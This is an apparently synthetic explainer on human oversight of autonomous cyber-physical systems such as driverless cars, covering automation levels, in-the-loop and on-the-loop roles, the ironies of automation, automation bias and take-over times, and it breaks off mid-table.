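# Can machines manage machines? Human oversight of autonomous cyber-physical systems

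## What does it mean for one machine to manage another?

A cyber-physical system uses software to sense and act on the physical world. Driverless taxis, power grids, insulin pumps and automated warehouses are examples. People once directed such systems minute by minute, watched them, and stepped in when something went wrong. Software now does much of this work, so one machine often gives another its orders, checks on it or overrides it, while the nearest person sits in a control room that may be hundreds of kilometres away. Researchers who study human oversight ask which of these jobs people should keep, and whether they can do them well.

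### One control loop, then several

The *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines a cyber-physical system as computation, communication, sensing and actuation (the means to move or change something) working with a physical system to "fulfill time-sensitive functions". Timing matters because a brake command that arrives a second late may be useless, whereas a payroll program can finish a minute late and still do its job. Lee's *Cyber Physical Systems* emphasizes feedback, in which the physical process changes what the computer calculates and the computer's output changes the physical process.

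A household thermostat is a simple example of a control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing, comparing with a goal, deciding and acting. If someone sets the thermostat to 20°C and the thermometer reads 18°C, the controller calculates that the room is two degrees too cold and switches on the boiler. When the reading rises slightly above 20°C, the controller switches the boiler off, the room cools and the cycle starts again. In the vocabulary that the University of Illinois teaches, the room is the plant, the thermometer is the sensor, the boiler is the actuator, and the rule that turns readings into switching is the control law. A timer that ran the boiler from six until eight every morning would be an open loop. It would not measure the result, so it would overheat the house on a mild day.

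A driverless taxi contains several nested control loops. The innermost resembles cruise control, which *Introduction to Control* (Bernhardsson, 2020) describes with four quantities: the throttle setting u, the car's speed v, the desired speed r, and the slope of the road, which disturbs the speed. The simplest useful rule is u = K(r − v), where K is a fixed number. The further the car falls below the desired speed, the wider the throttle opens. On a long climb, this rule leaves the car a little slow, because the throttle would close if the gap reached zero. Practical controllers therefore add a second term that grows for as long as the gap lasts. Drivers used to do all this themselves by watching the speedometer and adjusting the pedal. *Introduction to Control Systems*, a textbook chapter, uses a person steering a car with their eyes open as its example of a closed loop.

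Cruise control cannot set its own target speed, r. The driver sets it in an ordinary car, but in a driverless taxi it comes from the next outer control loop, which gets its own goal from the loop outside it.

| Loop | Typical cycle | What a person used to do | What software now does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor control | Hundredths of a second | Worked the pedals and the wheel | Adjusts motor, brakes and steering to match a commanded speed and path |
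| Trajectory planning | Tenths of a second | Judged gaps, changed lanes, slowed for pedestrians | Predicts how nearby road users will move and picks a path and speed for the next few seconds |
| Route choice | Minutes | Knew the streets or read a map | Computes a route from live traffic data and revises it on the way |
| Fleet dispatch | Seconds to hours | Sent cars to callers by radio | Matches cars to riders and sends idle cars to charge or to wait where it forecasts demand |

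A machine manages other machines when it gives them tasks or goals, monitors them, or overrides them, while each of them runs its own control loops. A thermostat controls a boiler but doesn't manage it, because it only switches the boiler on and off to meet a goal set by a person. In a driverless taxi service, the rider names a destination and software sets every goal below that. The dispatch software manages the car by giving it the destination, and the car steers, brakes and finds its way by itself.

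Outer loops can also extend far beyond one vehicle. *Science of design for societal-scale cyber-physical systems* (Sztipanovits, Koutsoukos and colleagues, 2019) describes traffic-aware navigation as a single large loop. Sensors report the flow of traffic, an algorithm recomputes routes, drivers accept or reject the advice, and their choices alter the traffic that the sensors report next. Drivers save time and fuel, but residents of previously quiet streets get noise, fumes and a greater risk of accidents. In a driverless fleet, there is no driver to reject the advice, so the vehicles follow the route planner's choice directly.

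### The four jobs of a manager

Managing consists of setting goals, assigning tasks, monitoring and intervening, whether a person or a machine does it. For example, a taxi company decides that cars should reach riders within five minutes and never exceed the speed limit. Dispatch software sends a particular car to the station. People or machines check whether the car is moving and on the right road, and can stop it.

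A machine can hold one of these jobs without the others. Dispatch software at a firm with human drivers may only assign tasks. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes an electronic safeguard that inserts boron rods and injects coolant when a nuclear reactor's condition becomes extremely abnormal. The safeguard monitors and intervenes, but it does not set how much electricity the plant should make, and the operators still take the follow-up actions and manage less threatening failures. In the other example, a person monitors and intervenes instead. Simple relay logic closes a lift's doors, and the lift operator only needs to watch for late passengers and override it with the "door open" button.

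Most arguments about machine management concern monitoring and intervening. A poor dispatch decision delays a rider by ten minutes, and the company can correct its software the next day, but when a pedestrian steps off the kerb, whoever or whatever is watching has only a second or two to act. People also disagree about goals, as the routing example shows, but councils and companies can settle those in advance and revise them later. According to Damm, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *A Reference Architecture of Human Cyber-Physical Systems*, if no person is there to intervene, the safety case (the developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough) must guarantee that the machine controls hazardous situations at least as well as human operators would.

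Monitoring is the least visible of the four, and people who do it well often do it without speaking. Bengler, Damm and colleagues (2024), in *A References Architecture for Human Cyber Physical Systems, Part II*, reanalysed a simulated Boeing 727 flight with three pilots and treated the autopilot as a fourth agent. Air traffic control gave the crew a new radio frequency, and the captain failed to read it back. The first officer looked at him, saw his puzzled expression, and supplied the number. When software joins such a crew, designers have to provide a signal that serves the same purpose as that look.

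### Automated or autonomous, and where the person stands

An automated machine follows fixed rules, while an autonomous machine chooses its actions in conditions that nobody listed beforehand. Van Lier, in *Autonomous and Collaborating Cyber-Physical Systems*, traces "autonomous" to the Greek words for "self" and "law". A lift door has to respond to little more than whether something is in its way. A driverless taxi may meet a mattress in the road, a flooded underpass, or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and no rule book covers every combination. Damm and colleagues describe the surroundings of such machines as at best partly known when the machines are designed.

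The difference is one of degree, and engineers have published several scales that divide it into numbered levels. An autonomous machine still works within limits that people set. A driverless taxi's developers, for example, confine it to an operational design domain, the conditions of place, weather, speed and traffic they designed it for.

Three phrases describe the person's position. A person is *in the loop* when the machine cannot proceed until that person acts, as when an insulin pump proposes a dose and waits for the patient to press a button.

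A person is *on the loop* when they watch a machine and can intervene, but the machine does not wait for their approval before acting. For example, staff who follow driverless lorries on a screen and can stop them are on the loop.

A person is *out of the loop* when they play no part while the machine runs. An airbag inflates within a few hundredths of a second of a crash, long before anyone in the car could approve it.

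Because control loops nest, one person can be in one loop, on another and out of a third at the same time. A fleet supervisor might have to approve closing a district to every car, watch a single car's route with the power to change it, and have no part in that car's braking. A company's assurance that it keeps a human in the loop therefore means little unless the company specifies which loop.

In *supervisory control*, a person sets goals for a machine and monitors it while the machine closes its own control loop. Sheridan and Hennessy explain the term by analogy with a supervisor who gives staff general directives, which the staff turn into detailed actions and report back on in summary. They divide the supervisor's work into a five-step cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. Small adjustments happen constantly within the monitoring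 step, while lessons from experience reach the next plan only after a long delay.

One supervisor with one computer may serve many lower-level controllers, and Sheridan and Hennessy allowed for further layers of computers in between. They also noted that in a complex system that partly runs itself, the supervisor cannot be aware of every event at once and may be unable to weigh every factor even when all the information is available. Their report came out of a two-day meeting of nine experts, so it offers working concepts and conjectures rather than experimental results. The concepts have lasted, though, and with them machine management can be described as software taking over some or all of the supervisor's five steps.

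### From the steam governor to the automated mine

Machines that monitor and correct a physical process are much older than computers. *Historical introduction*, a chapter on the origins of control, records that Jean-Simon Bonnemain patented a temperature controller in France in 1783. Its metal rod flexed as the temperature changed, and he used it to run central heating. In the late 1780s James Watt adapted the governor, a device that kept windmills turning at a steady rate, to the steam engine. Two metal balls spun with the engine and swung outward as it sped up, closing the steam valve. An attendant no longer had to monitor and correct one quantity, the engine's speed, but people still decided what that speed should be.

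During the twentieth century, refineries, chemical works and power stations added such loops until a single plant might have hundreds. Operators moved from the valves to control rooms, where they changed target values and dealt with alarms. Sheridan and Hennessy had this work in mind, along with aircraft and ships. They called themselves and their colleagues "neophytes" at designing systems in which a person oversees a computer, and observed that government and industry were adopting the technology whether or not the science was ready. Computers had not yet replaced the supervisor's judgment. The prevailing belief was that people did far better than any computer in non-routine situations, partly because nobody could write down the equations and criteria a computer would need.

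The next step came from data centres. In October 2001 IBM warned in a manifesto that computing systems were growing too complex for people to install, tune and repair. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) set out the company's answer, named after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and temperature without conscious thought. Each managed element, such as a database or a storage unit, is paired with an autonomic manager, a program that monitors the element and its surroundings, analyses the readings, plans a response and executes it, drawing on a common store of knowledge throughout. Engineers abbreviate this cycle to MAPE-K. The element's goals may come from its designer, from agreements with other elements, or from elements with authority over it, so a machine can do even the first of the four jobs.

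Kephart and Chess illustrate the idea with an accounting system that installs an upgrade of five software modules. Within minutes, automatic tests find faulty output in three of the new modules, and the system returns to its old version. A separate program then analyzes the log files, infers which of the three caused the problem, and sends a report to a human developer, who does the repair. Kephart and Chess expected software to take on this role gradually, first collecting information, later suggesting actions, and eventually making lower-level decisions as people's faith in it grew. This was a proposal, which Kephart called a "grand-challenge vision" in *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing*.

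Engineers who apply the cycle to physical machines can't undo a lorry crash by restoring yesterday's version of the software, as they could undo a fault in an accounting program. Some have responded by bringing people back into the cycle. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) applies it to a group of emergency-response drones and adds models, updated during flight, that support a partnership with people in all four phases.

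Mines and warehouses were early adopters of machine management. In Australian iron-ore mines, central software assigns loads and routes to driverless haul trucks while staff in a distant city monitor them. In many large warehouses, software sends mobile robots to fetch shelves and directs human workers to the items they should pick, so it manages both robots and people. These sites keep the public out, which removes many of the conditions that nobody could list in advance. Driverless taxis on city streets still face those conditions. Some developers are now trying general-purpose AI models to direct robots.

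### The dispute over real-time authority

People on both sides of the argument generally leave the choice of goals to humans. They disagree about the moment of action.

Some hold that a person must keep real-time authority, meaning the power to approve, refuse or stop an action while it is under way. An autonomous machine will eventually meet something its designers did not foresee, and a person may recognise what the software misreads. A check that shares the machine's design may also fail at the same time as the machine. Others object on moral grounds, which better software would not address. Sztipanovits and colleagues report that in Germany it is unconstitutional to leave life-and-death decisions to automation, citing a Constitutional Court ruling about hijacked aircraft. They are arguing by analogy, because the law that the court struck down in 2006 let the defence minister order the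 air force to shoot down an airliner, which was a human decision.

Others think people should set the limits beforehand and answer for the results, while machines do the monitoring. Software reacts in milliseconds, does not tire, and can follow every vehicle in a fleet at once. A person who gets two seconds' warning may only add delay, and may then take the blame.

*We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, a Communications of the ACM post by the engineer Rahul Chandel, prompted a debate between the two positions in a neighbouring field. His team ran a platform that sent two million messages a second across 47 markets, yet each new algorithm waited weeks for legal and compliance review. He proposed building the rules into the software, along with kill switches and routes to human review. A reader objected that governance requires separation of powers, and compared the plan to letting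 corporations write and enforce their own laws. Chandel replied that people would write the rules and that the software would have to halt and pass any high-stakes matter to a person.

He was writing about fraud checks and regulatory notices, and he gave no figures for his claim that the automated checks were more reliable than manual review. His answer to the objection also depends on the halt being safe. That holds for a suspicious payment, which can wait for a compliance officer, but a car at motorway speed cannot always stop safely where it is, and the person who receives the call may need more time to understand the scene than the car has. Whether human authority adds safety in those seconds depends on how well people and machines monitor and intervene in practice.

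## Where do people sit as autonomy grows?

Researchers have to define a person's job before they can measure how well that person supervises a machine. Engineers have usually defined it with numbered levels, from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything. Two of these scales, one for undersea robots and one for cars, still shape how companies and regulators describe autonomy. More recent work classifies the person's role by what would happen if the person did nothing.

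### Ten levels, from the seabed

In the 1970s divers were reaching the limits of depth and skill, and nobody could yet build a robot that handled unfamiliar underwater jobs by itself. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the options between these two, in which a person on the surface directs a vehicle or mechanical arm with a computer's help. T. L. Brooks, a student in the same MIT laboratory, was building one such arm. To unscrew a nut, the operator guided the arm to it, recorded the position and entered a rule telling the arm to turn the nut, then pull, and to turn again if it met more than a set force, which meant the nut was still attached. The computer repeated the cycle until the nut came free. The operator could take over at any time by pulling the control stick.

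Sheridan and Verplank described ten ways to divide work between a person and a computer. Their original table ran to three pages, and most people know the condensed version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens printed in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000). The right-hand column of the table below applies the condensed version to a car that reaches a closed road.

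| Level | What the computer does | At the closed road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The driver finds a detour |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The screen shows every detour |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | The screen shows the best three |
| 4 | Recommends one | The screen shows one, and the driver takes it or ignores it |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The car takes the detour once the driver presses "yes" |
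| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The car takes the detour after ten seconds unless the driver presses "no" |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The car turns off and announces it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The car turns off and explains if the driver asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the software rates the news as important | The car announces long detours and makes short ones silently |
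| 10 | Decides and acts without reference to the person | The car turns off, with no notice and no override |

The scale measures how a person and a computer share authority over one decision, and how much the person learns about it. It doesn't cover which of them noticed that the road was closed. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split the machine's work into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting) and rated each separately, from fully manual to fully automatic.

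A single number for a system's autonomy would hide which functions are automated. In a power-grid control room, for example, sensors collect thousands of readings and software forecasts which line will overload, so gathering and analyzing information are almost fully automatic, but an engineer may still choose which line to disconnect. A welding robot that repeats a fixed path has nearly the opposite profile, because it acts automatically but gathers little information and decides nothing.

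Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose each setting mainly by its effect on the people who work with the machine, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. They warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can require new coordination. By these criteria, a designer might fully automate the forecasts but leave disconnection to the engineer, since a mistake there could black out a hospital.

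### One car at three driving levels

The best-known scale, from the engineering body SAE International, sorts driving systems into levels 0 to 5 by who performs the driving task and who takes over when the software cannot continue. At level 0 a car may warn the driver or brake briefly in an emergency, but the driver does all the sustained work. Level 1 software controls either steering or speed, and level 2 software controls both. From level 3 upwards the software performs the complete driving task, including crash avoidance, according to SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Level 5 removes the limits of the operational design domain, so the car can go wherever a competent human driver could.

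Suppose a car travelling at 90 km/h on a motorway approaches roadworks where the lane markings disappear. At level 2, the software holds the lane and the distance to the car in front, but the driver must watch the road, notice the cones and correct the steering at once, with or without a warning. The car covers 25 metres every second, so a driver who looks up two seconds late has already travelled 50 metres.

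At level 3, the software monitors the road and the driver may read a magazine. When the software detects that the car is about to leave its operational design domain, it sounds a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds. At 90 km/h, the car travels 125 metres if the driver takes five seconds to respond. SAE's standard compares the driver's duty to hearing a telephone ring, which a person can do without watching the telephone. The driver must also respond without a request to an obvious mechanical fault, such as a broken suspension part. A level 3 car may brake to a stop if nobody responds, but the level doesn't require it to reach safety without the driver's help.

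At level 4, the software monitors the road and deals with the problem. It might take the exit before the cones or stop on the hard shoulder, which would be its minimal risk condition. The person inside can sleep, because the car's safety cannot depend on anyone answering a request. A remote worker may advise the car on how to get past the cones, which has its own staffing problems, but the car has to remain safe while it waits.

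The person's duties change in jumps from level to level. The software takes over the duty to watch at level 3 and the duty to respond at level 4. The boundary between those two levels caused enough confusion that the 2021 edition, written jointly with the International Organization for Standardization, clarified it and added terms for remote support, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021).

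### Objections to levels

Sheridan wrote in 2000 that people had taken the ten levels more seriously than he expected. One common complaint is that a numbered scale makes autonomy look like a single quantity, where every gain for the machine is a loss for the person and the highest level is the goal. Automatic emergency braking doesn't fit such a scale, because it gives software full authority for a fraction of a second and leaves the driver in charge for the rest of the journey. The four-function model is one reply to this complaint. SAE's reply is that a level describes a feature while it is running, not the vehicle as a whole, so the same car can park itself at level 4 and drive home at level 2.

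Some researchers doubt that levels of automation are worth revising. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* that opened with a critique of these frameworks by David Kaber of North Carolina State University. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that Kaber's remedies would not be enough. They questioned whether levels predict how people perform with a machine or help anyone design or run a highly automated system. Their objection applies most to Parasuraman and colleagues, who offered their model as a basis for design decisions. It applies less to SAE's scale, which assigns duties without predicting how well people will perform them.

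Systems at the same level of automation can also divide work between people and machines differently. Two taxi services may both run at level 4, one with a remote adviser for every three cars and the other with one for every fifty. SAE's newer terms can be used to name the adviser's role, but the level alone doesn't show how many advisers there are or what they can see.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, object that levels assume a single loop, with people either inside or outside it. They trace this assumption to John Boyd's military model, which divides decision-making into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Boyd thought most of the difficulty lay in orienting, or making sense of what one observes, but levels concentrate on deciding and acting. A driver may therefore have full authority to brake without realising that the car has mistaken a lorry for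 a bridge.

### Gates and switches

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) count the step from level 5 to level 6 as a change in kind, which the numbering of the ten levels doesn't show. At level 5 the computer waits for approval, and at level 6 it proceeds unless somebody objects.

A person is *constitutive* if the process cannot produce any output without their contribution, and *corrective* if the process produces its output by default but the person can prevent, change or override it. Baum and Laux compare the constitutive person to a gate and the corrective person to a switch. These definitions distinguish "in the loop" from "on the loop" by whether the machine still acts when the person is taken away.

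A machine that needs approval to act will do nothing if its approver falls asleep, while one that is only monitored will carry on without supervision. Requiring approval is safer for a lane change, because a car that gets no answer can usually stay in its lane, but it would be deadly for emergency braking, when the car can't wait for an answer.

One person can hold different positions in a machine's nested loops. In Baum and Laux's example, a driver is constitutive for lane changes, which the car prompts them to confirm, and corrective for routing, which they can override. Emergency braking happens too fast for them to correct. By the same test, a level 2 driver is corrective from moment to moment, because the car will keep steering for a while without them. SAE, though, counts their watching as part of the driving.

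Corrective oversight can happen at three different times:

- *Synchronous* oversight takes place before an output has its effect. A supervisor who watches driverless lorries and can stop them is the usual case. An office that holds a day's decisions for review before releasing them also qualifies, since what matters is whether the correction arrives in time.
- *Asynchronous* oversight comes afterwards. An engineer who reads the week's logs and adjusts the software can improve next week's driving but cannot undo Tuesday's collision.
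- *Anticipatory* oversight sets limits in advance. Someone who adjusts the distance at which emergency braking begins has no part in any particular stop, but influences all of them.

Every design choice constrains what a machine does later, so Baum and Laux add conditions to keep anticipatory oversight from covering all of engineering. The person must be setting limits for a live system in a particular context, and must be able to revise them after seeing how the machine behaves. They suggest that anticipatory oversight may remain workable when machines act too quickly, or on too large a scale, for people to review individual decisions, but the objection about unforeseen situations still applies.

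A person who approves a system's decisions may not be overseeing it. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone whose preparation and position allow them to monitor a process and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. A person who clicks "approve" on every request is constitutive, meaning that the process stops without them, but they reduce no risk. A monitor who watches closely and never intervenes may still reduce risk considerably, because they would have stopped a bad decision if there had been one.

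How well people can oversee a system also depends heavily on where they get their information. Baum and Laux contrast a warehouse operator, who watches camera feeds and independently judges what the robots are doing, with an intensive-care clinician who has used an early-warning system for so long that they assess risk the way it does. The clinician can still override the system but is less able to notice what it misses. The same problem would affect someone monitoring a car remotely if their screen showed only the objects the car's software had detected. If the software missed a cyclist, the person would too, so a single fault would defeat both safeguards, which is a common-cause failure.

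Holding both kinds of role at once creates a conflict. Taking part keeps people engaged, but it can make them lose the distance they need to criticise. Where nobody else can do the job, Baum and Laux recommend a second, independent layer of people who review patterns across many decisions, and displays that show operators when their judgment differs from an independent benchmark. They accept that neither measure removes the conflict.

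### Oversight and control

Baum and Laux use "oversight" for any corrective role that meets their standard. Manheim and Homewood distinguish oversight from control by timing and purpose. For them, control means operational measures that prevent failures before or during a machine's work. Oversight either comes afterwards or belongs to management and governance, and it detects failures, repairs them, or gives firms a reason to avoid future ones.

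Manheim and Homewood take their distinction between control and oversight partly from research on company boards, which describes control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight as watching what others do without doing it oneself. For a driverless taxi, a speed limiter and a staffed remote stop button are both forms of control. A monthly review of near misses is oversight, and it prevents harm only if someone then changes the limiter or the software. They conclude that any oversight meant to prevent harm requires some form of control.

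Control by fixed rules works when engineers can describe the machine and every relevant situation, as they can for a fuel-injection pump, which runs far too fast for a person to supervise. It becomes unreliable when the surroundings change or the range of possible actions is open-ended. Oversight after the event suits harm that people can reverse, such as a fraudulent payment that a bank can return.

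Manheim and Homewood also describe "active oversight", in which a person monitors in real time and intervenes, but this is hard to distinguish from control. They acknowledge the difficulty with the example of an inspector who rejects faulty goods on a production line. A manager could correctly describe the inspector as overseeing the line or as part of it. Even so, they advise that a company should record, for each risk, which method it relies on, what the person does, what conditions the method needs and how it could fail.

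A change of use can remove those conditions without any change to the machine. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose safety plan relies on an occupant who can take over in heavy rain. The plan no longer works if parents use the car to send their children to school. Another car might be designed to pull over and wait for instructions, relying on someone inside to notice if something has gone wrong. This doesn't work if the car carries only parcels.

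### The case against the loop

Other critics would drop the word "loop". In the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen accuse policymakers of adopting "on the loop" to move people further from the machines. They recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of nuclear attack was a malfunction. Petrov had 30 minutes, they write, while present-day systems decide in milliseconds. They add that no single person can understand all of a system's sensors, data and code, that network delays make remote supervision harder still, and that people get bored, a claim that experiments can test. They would rather involve experts throughout a system's life. In Baum and Laux's terms this is largely anticipatory and asynchronous oversight, so the two pieces differ mainly on whether to keep the old phrase,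 and less on what people should do.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the phrase "in the loop" merges two meanings. Someone kept in the loop by a colleague receives information and normally need not act. In a control loop, commands also flow back to the machine. A company that promises a human in the loop may therefore suggest that a person can command the machine when that person only receives information. Wilson and colleagues call this humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing. They note that some European rules apply only to decisions made solely by machine, which gives firms an incentive to add a person in name only.

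Wilson and colleagues mainly target software that makes decisions about people, in fields such as healthcare and finance, where they say the outcome does not routinely feed back to the sources of the information. That may be too sweeping. Predictive policing, which Manheim and Homewood mention as a case where feedback hides errors, sends officers to places with many recorded crimes, and their presence produces more records. Wilson and colleagues accept that remotely operated robots contain a real loop and that a person can be part of it. The loop metaphor is therefore literally true of most cyber-physical systems. Their warning still applies to a control room where staff can see every vehicle but cannot stop any of them.

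They propose asking who is involved, what those people can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any effect. The table below applies those questions to six positions. The adviser on request is constitutive if the machine waits for an answer. Otherwise, the adviser only supplies information.

| Position | What the person does | Can prevent | Cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Steers, brakes or moves the machine directly | Harm they notice in time and have the controls to avoid | Harm that unfolds faster than they can react, and their own mistakes |
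| Approver | Gives or refuses permission for a particular action | That action, simply by not answering | Harm caused by waiting, or by actions that need no permission |
| Monitor | Watches a running machine and can stop or redirect it | Harm that develops slowly enough to see and interrupt | Sudden events, and anything missing from the display |
| Adviser on request | Answers when the machine reports a difficulty | A wrong guess in a situation the software has flagged as unclear | Errors the software does not detect, because no request arrives |
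| Rule-setter | Sets limits in advance and revises them | Whole classes of action at any speed, such as driving in snow | Harm in situations the rules do not cover, or where the software misjudges whether a rule applies |
| Auditor | Reviews logs, complaints and accidents afterwards | A repeat of the failure, if someone acts on the findings | The failure under review, and any that left no trace in the records |

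## How well do people supervise machines that usually work?

Monitoring a machine and approving its actions both get harder as the machine improves, because the person has less to do between failures and less practice at handling them. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained this in a paper about process plants and aircraft that researchers still use as a starting point.

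### What automation leaves behind

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which form an arbitrary collection of difficult jobs. The operator usually also has to monitor the automatic controls and take over when they fail.

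Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a chemical process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around its target. These skills fade without use. After years of monitoring, a former expert may control the plant like a novice, and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

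The operator also needs to understand the plant, and people learn this mainly by running it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day depended on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same knowledge. Even an expert needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone called by an alarm has to act without that preparation.

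Experiments going back to Norman Mackworth's work in the 1940s showed that even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to monitor the process instead, which leaves the question of who will notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

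A good controller can also hide a fault. If a tank starts to leak, the controller opens the inlet valve a little further and the level stays constant. The operator sees a normal reading until the valve is fully open and the level suddenly drops. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and to raise an alarm when they were making unusually large corrections to keep a reading steady.

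Her last difficulty is that an operator cannot check each of the computer's decisions as it happens, because the company installed the computer to decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can. At best, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company automated the task because human judgment was inadequate, it has little reason to prefer the operator's judgment to the computer's when they disagree.

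### The out-of-the-loop problem

Bainbridge drew on other people's studies rather than running her own experiment. Later researchers tested her argument by giving people different amounts of automatic help and then switching it off. People who had been watching often recovered more slowly than people who had been doing the work. The researchers called this the *out-of-the-loop performance problem*, though it mainly affects people who are on the loop and have to take over.

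In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave volunteers a navigation task with an expert system (software that applies stored rules) and varied how much of the decision it made. When the system failed, the people who knew least about the current situation took longest to decide. Endsley and Kiris attributed this partly to the change from working out a route to passively receiving one. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* cites their work for the hope that a moderate level of automation could bring most of the benefit while keeping people ready to take over.

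The 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, which Jamieson and Skraaning discuss in their critique of automation levels, tested this hope using 18 experiments. For each experiment, Onnasch's team ranked the conditions from least to most automated and calculated the rank correlation between automation and people's results. This correlation is +1 if results always rise with automation, −1 if they always fall, and 0 if they have no overall tendency to rise or fall.

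| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and the person took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation improved routine work but made recovery from failures worse. There was no safe middle setting, because each step up in automation seemed to make recovery somewhat worse. The trade-off was sharpest in six experiments that compared software that only analysed information with software that also chose the action. In those six, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with recovery.

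The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured recovery. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments, and the rankings show the direction of an effect but not its size. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that results from simple tasks can predict performance in a complex plant, because they think the two differ in kind. Air traffic controllers or reactor crews may therefore do better or worse than these averages imply. Still, the finding fits Bainbridge's account, in which people stay ready by making decisions themselves.

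The person also has to know when to take over. Immanuel Barshi, who studies pilots and astronauts at NASA, considers this the hardest part of being on the loop (*In, On, and Out of the Loop*, 2024). He gives the example of Korean Air Lines flight 007, which Soviet forces shot down in 1983 after it strayed off course. The crew had probably not noticed that the autopilot was still holding a compass heading and had never switched to following the planned route. The autopilot was working properly in the wrong mode, so no alarm alerted the pilots to intervene.

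### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. It leads to errors of omission, in which people do nothing because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which they follow its bad advice.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran an experiment with 80 student volunteers on a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer that monitored the flight and advised them, while the other half had only the instruments. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the researchers told both groups that the instruments were completely reliable. The aided volunteers missed roughly two in five of the events that the computer failed to announce, even though the instruments showed them, while the unaided group missed very few. Many of the aided volunteers also followed the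 computer's advice when the instruments contradicted it.

Deferring to a good machine is often reasonable, even if the resulting errors look like carelessness. Suppose a machine correctly classifies 99 in every 100 objects as harmless or dangerous, and a person judging independently gets 90 right. In 1,000 cases, the machine will be right and the person wrong about 99 times (0.99 × 0.10 × 1,000), and the reverse will happen about nine times. When they disagree, the machine is right 11 times out of 12. A sensible supervisor would learn to defer to the machine, and would then catch none of its errors.

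The supervisor can escape this trap with evidence that the machine lacks. A remote worker whose camera shows a police officer waving has a good reason to overrule software that has detected only a pedestrian. Baum and Laux warned that a second opinion based on the same display is much less useful.

### Drivers with less to do

Cars provide the most evidence from ordinary life. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combines 41 studies that compared manual driving with level 2 driving, in which the driver must still watch the road. The studies covered 1,482 drivers; 19 were done on real roads and 22 in simulators.

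Drivers looked away from the road more when the software was on, by 0.51 standard deviations, which researchers usually describe as a medium difference. Tests found no sign that journals had inflated this figure by favouring striking results. The drivers' mental workload hardly changed, at 0.04 standard deviations, so supervising the car was on average no easier than driving it. Vasta and Biondi suggest that bored drivers look for something to occupy them.

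The evidence on phones and other side tasks is less clear. In simulators, drivers did many more side tasks with the software on, by 0.76 standard deviations, but that figure comes from only three groups of drivers. On real roads, the difference was 0.11, which could be due to chance. The road figure may understate the problem, because in nearly all of the studies a researcher sat in the car, and few people would pick up a phone in front of one.

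Supervision may get worse with experience. Vasta and Biondi describe research by Dunn and colleagues, who recorded drivers over long periods. One group of 30 looked away more and did more visual or manual side tasks with the software on, while a second group of 120 did not. Dunn and colleagues proposed that drivers grow complacent as they get used to the system. If so, an hour-long experiment would miss much of the effect, and drivers would be least attentive after the car had performed well for months.

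US safety guidelines treat looking away from the road for more than two seconds at a time as a sign of dangerous distraction. The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, was looking down for much longer.

### The time budget

Even a driver who hears a warning needs time to look up, understand the scene and act. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compiles 129 studies of how long this takes. The average in such experiments is typically around three seconds, during which a car at 108 km/h travels 90 metres.

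Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second and a stationary lorry is 150 metres ahead when the warning sounds. The car does not brake until the driver does. Under hard braking of 7 metres per second squared, it then needs v²/2a = 900/14, or about 64 metres, to stop.

| Time to take over | Distance covered before braking | What happens at the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 30 m | The car stops 56 m short |
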